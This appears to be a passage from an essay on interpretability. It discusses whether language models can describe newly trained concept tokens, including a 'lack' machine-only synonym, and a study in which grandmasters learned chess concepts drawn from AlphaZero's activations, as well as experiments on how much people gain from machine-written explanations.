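Such descriptions may not be reliable. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, much as people can speak their native language fluently without being able to state its grammar. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. If the description is good, the model should behave in much the same way.

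For the longer descriptions, Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised the answers as an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. The single-word synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25%, and the best single-word synonym closed 39%.

A high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate. The instruction for wrong answers was to be confused or unhelpful, make spelling mistakes, or reply with random characters. It closed 127% of the gap, so the answers were even worse than those the word was trained on. The description had roughly the right effect on the score, even though "random characters" is a poor definition of "wrong".

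In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the new word for one-sentence answers, though people don't use "lack" to mean anything like "short". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though nobody had trained that model on the new word.

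Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. People already have the concept involved, since everyone understands short answers. They didn't know that "lack" would lead to short answers until they tried it.

Models can also produce strange words that probably don't stand for unfamiliar concepts. Park and colleagues trained a new token to stand for answers suitable for young children. When they asked Mistral about it, the model sometimes used the word "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. They suspect that the word was a failed attempt to produce the new token, which the model had never had to write in training.

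These experiments mostly used concepts that people already had, for which a new word may not be necessary. In Park and colleagues' tests, plain instructions worked about as well as the new word for short answers, and better for children's answers. *Concept Tokens* (2026) later trained the new token on written definitions instead of examples, so its method can't be used until somebody has defined the concept.

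The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", which Hewitt and colleagues defined as an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers met this definition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma therefore learned a concept defined by another model's probabilities, but nobody tested whether people could learn it.

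### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested people using chess concepts taken from AlphaZero's activations.

AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for directions along which its activations extended further throughout the continuation it chose than in ones it rejected. Each such direction was a candidate concept, a possible reason for the plan. They then applied two filters:

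- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept applied, and trained it on some of those positions. They checked that it improved on new ones, and that it learned more than from randomly chosen positions.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on grandmasters' games.

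Less than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. Many of the others were probably familiar ideas, or applied to only one position.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each round. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

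| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where a pawn could drive it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of the black king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two.

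The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, without teaching them any particular concept. A comparison group that studied solutions for unrelated concepts would have helped to separate these effects, but the study had none.

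The scores may also understate what the players learned. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the players often mentioned that move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

However, the teaching clearly failed in at least one case. The preprint describes a concept of gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more weight to material and king safety, and that this concept may need more examples.

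The results are encouraging for Explanatory Optimism, but they don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The researchers chose teachable concepts, considered only those with a single direction, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. Most people might be unable to learn a concept that a champion can learn from four examples. Such a concept counts as "human-understandable" only if it is enough for one person to understand it.

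### What counts as understanding a feature

The grandmasters' progress is hard to classify because nobody can say exactly what they learned. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. If the players did learn the concept, they can use it without being able to define it.

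A name is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Automated labelling has named millions of latents, but people can repeat a label without knowing when the latent will be active.

Kim and colleagues propose testing whether someone can predict if the feature is active on new inputs, then comparing the predictions with the model's activations. This is a better test than naming because the person can be wrong. But the person must predict without looking up the answers, since someone with the full list of combinations for the 20-property feature would score perfectly without understanding it.

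When researchers can't check the right answer for each input, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether people perform better at a task, for example by whether a chess player's rating improves. The computer scientist Donald Michie had set a similar standard in 1988. He called machine learning "weak" if a system only improves its own performance, "strong" if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, and "ultra-strong" if it teaches people to perform better as well. The usual measure of this last kind is

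gain = people's score after studying the machine's explanation − people's score after learning by themselves

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) show why the comparison with learning alone matters. They taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, an even split always leaves four, whereas a test that singles out one fault usually leaves seven. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models explained the rules in plain English.

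The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 learned alone, 62 received the machine-written explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two similar problems. Among people who had done well on their first attempt, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the machine-written ones did not. Yet language models acting as judges had rated machine-written explanations more highly than older ones based on hand-written templates. Ai and colleagues think the machine-written explanations were too long for such a simple task. They used language models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might do better. Still, people may learn nothing from a correct, well-written explanation, and their failure doesn't show that the idea is beyond them, since the idea here can be stated in a sentence.

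Deriving a feature is different from all of these. The grandmasters couldn't have derived any of their moves from AlphaZero's weights. Someone who worked through the arithmetic could derive a feature's value on any input and still be unable to guess its value on the next one. It seems best to set a higher standard for explaining a network than either of them meets, which is that people can predict, without repeating the whole calculation, both when a feature will be active and what will happen if someone changes it. People can meet this standard to different degrees, but nobody could meet it for an alien feature. Researchers could still compute when such a feature was active, switch it off and measure the effect, so they would have some control over it without understanding it.
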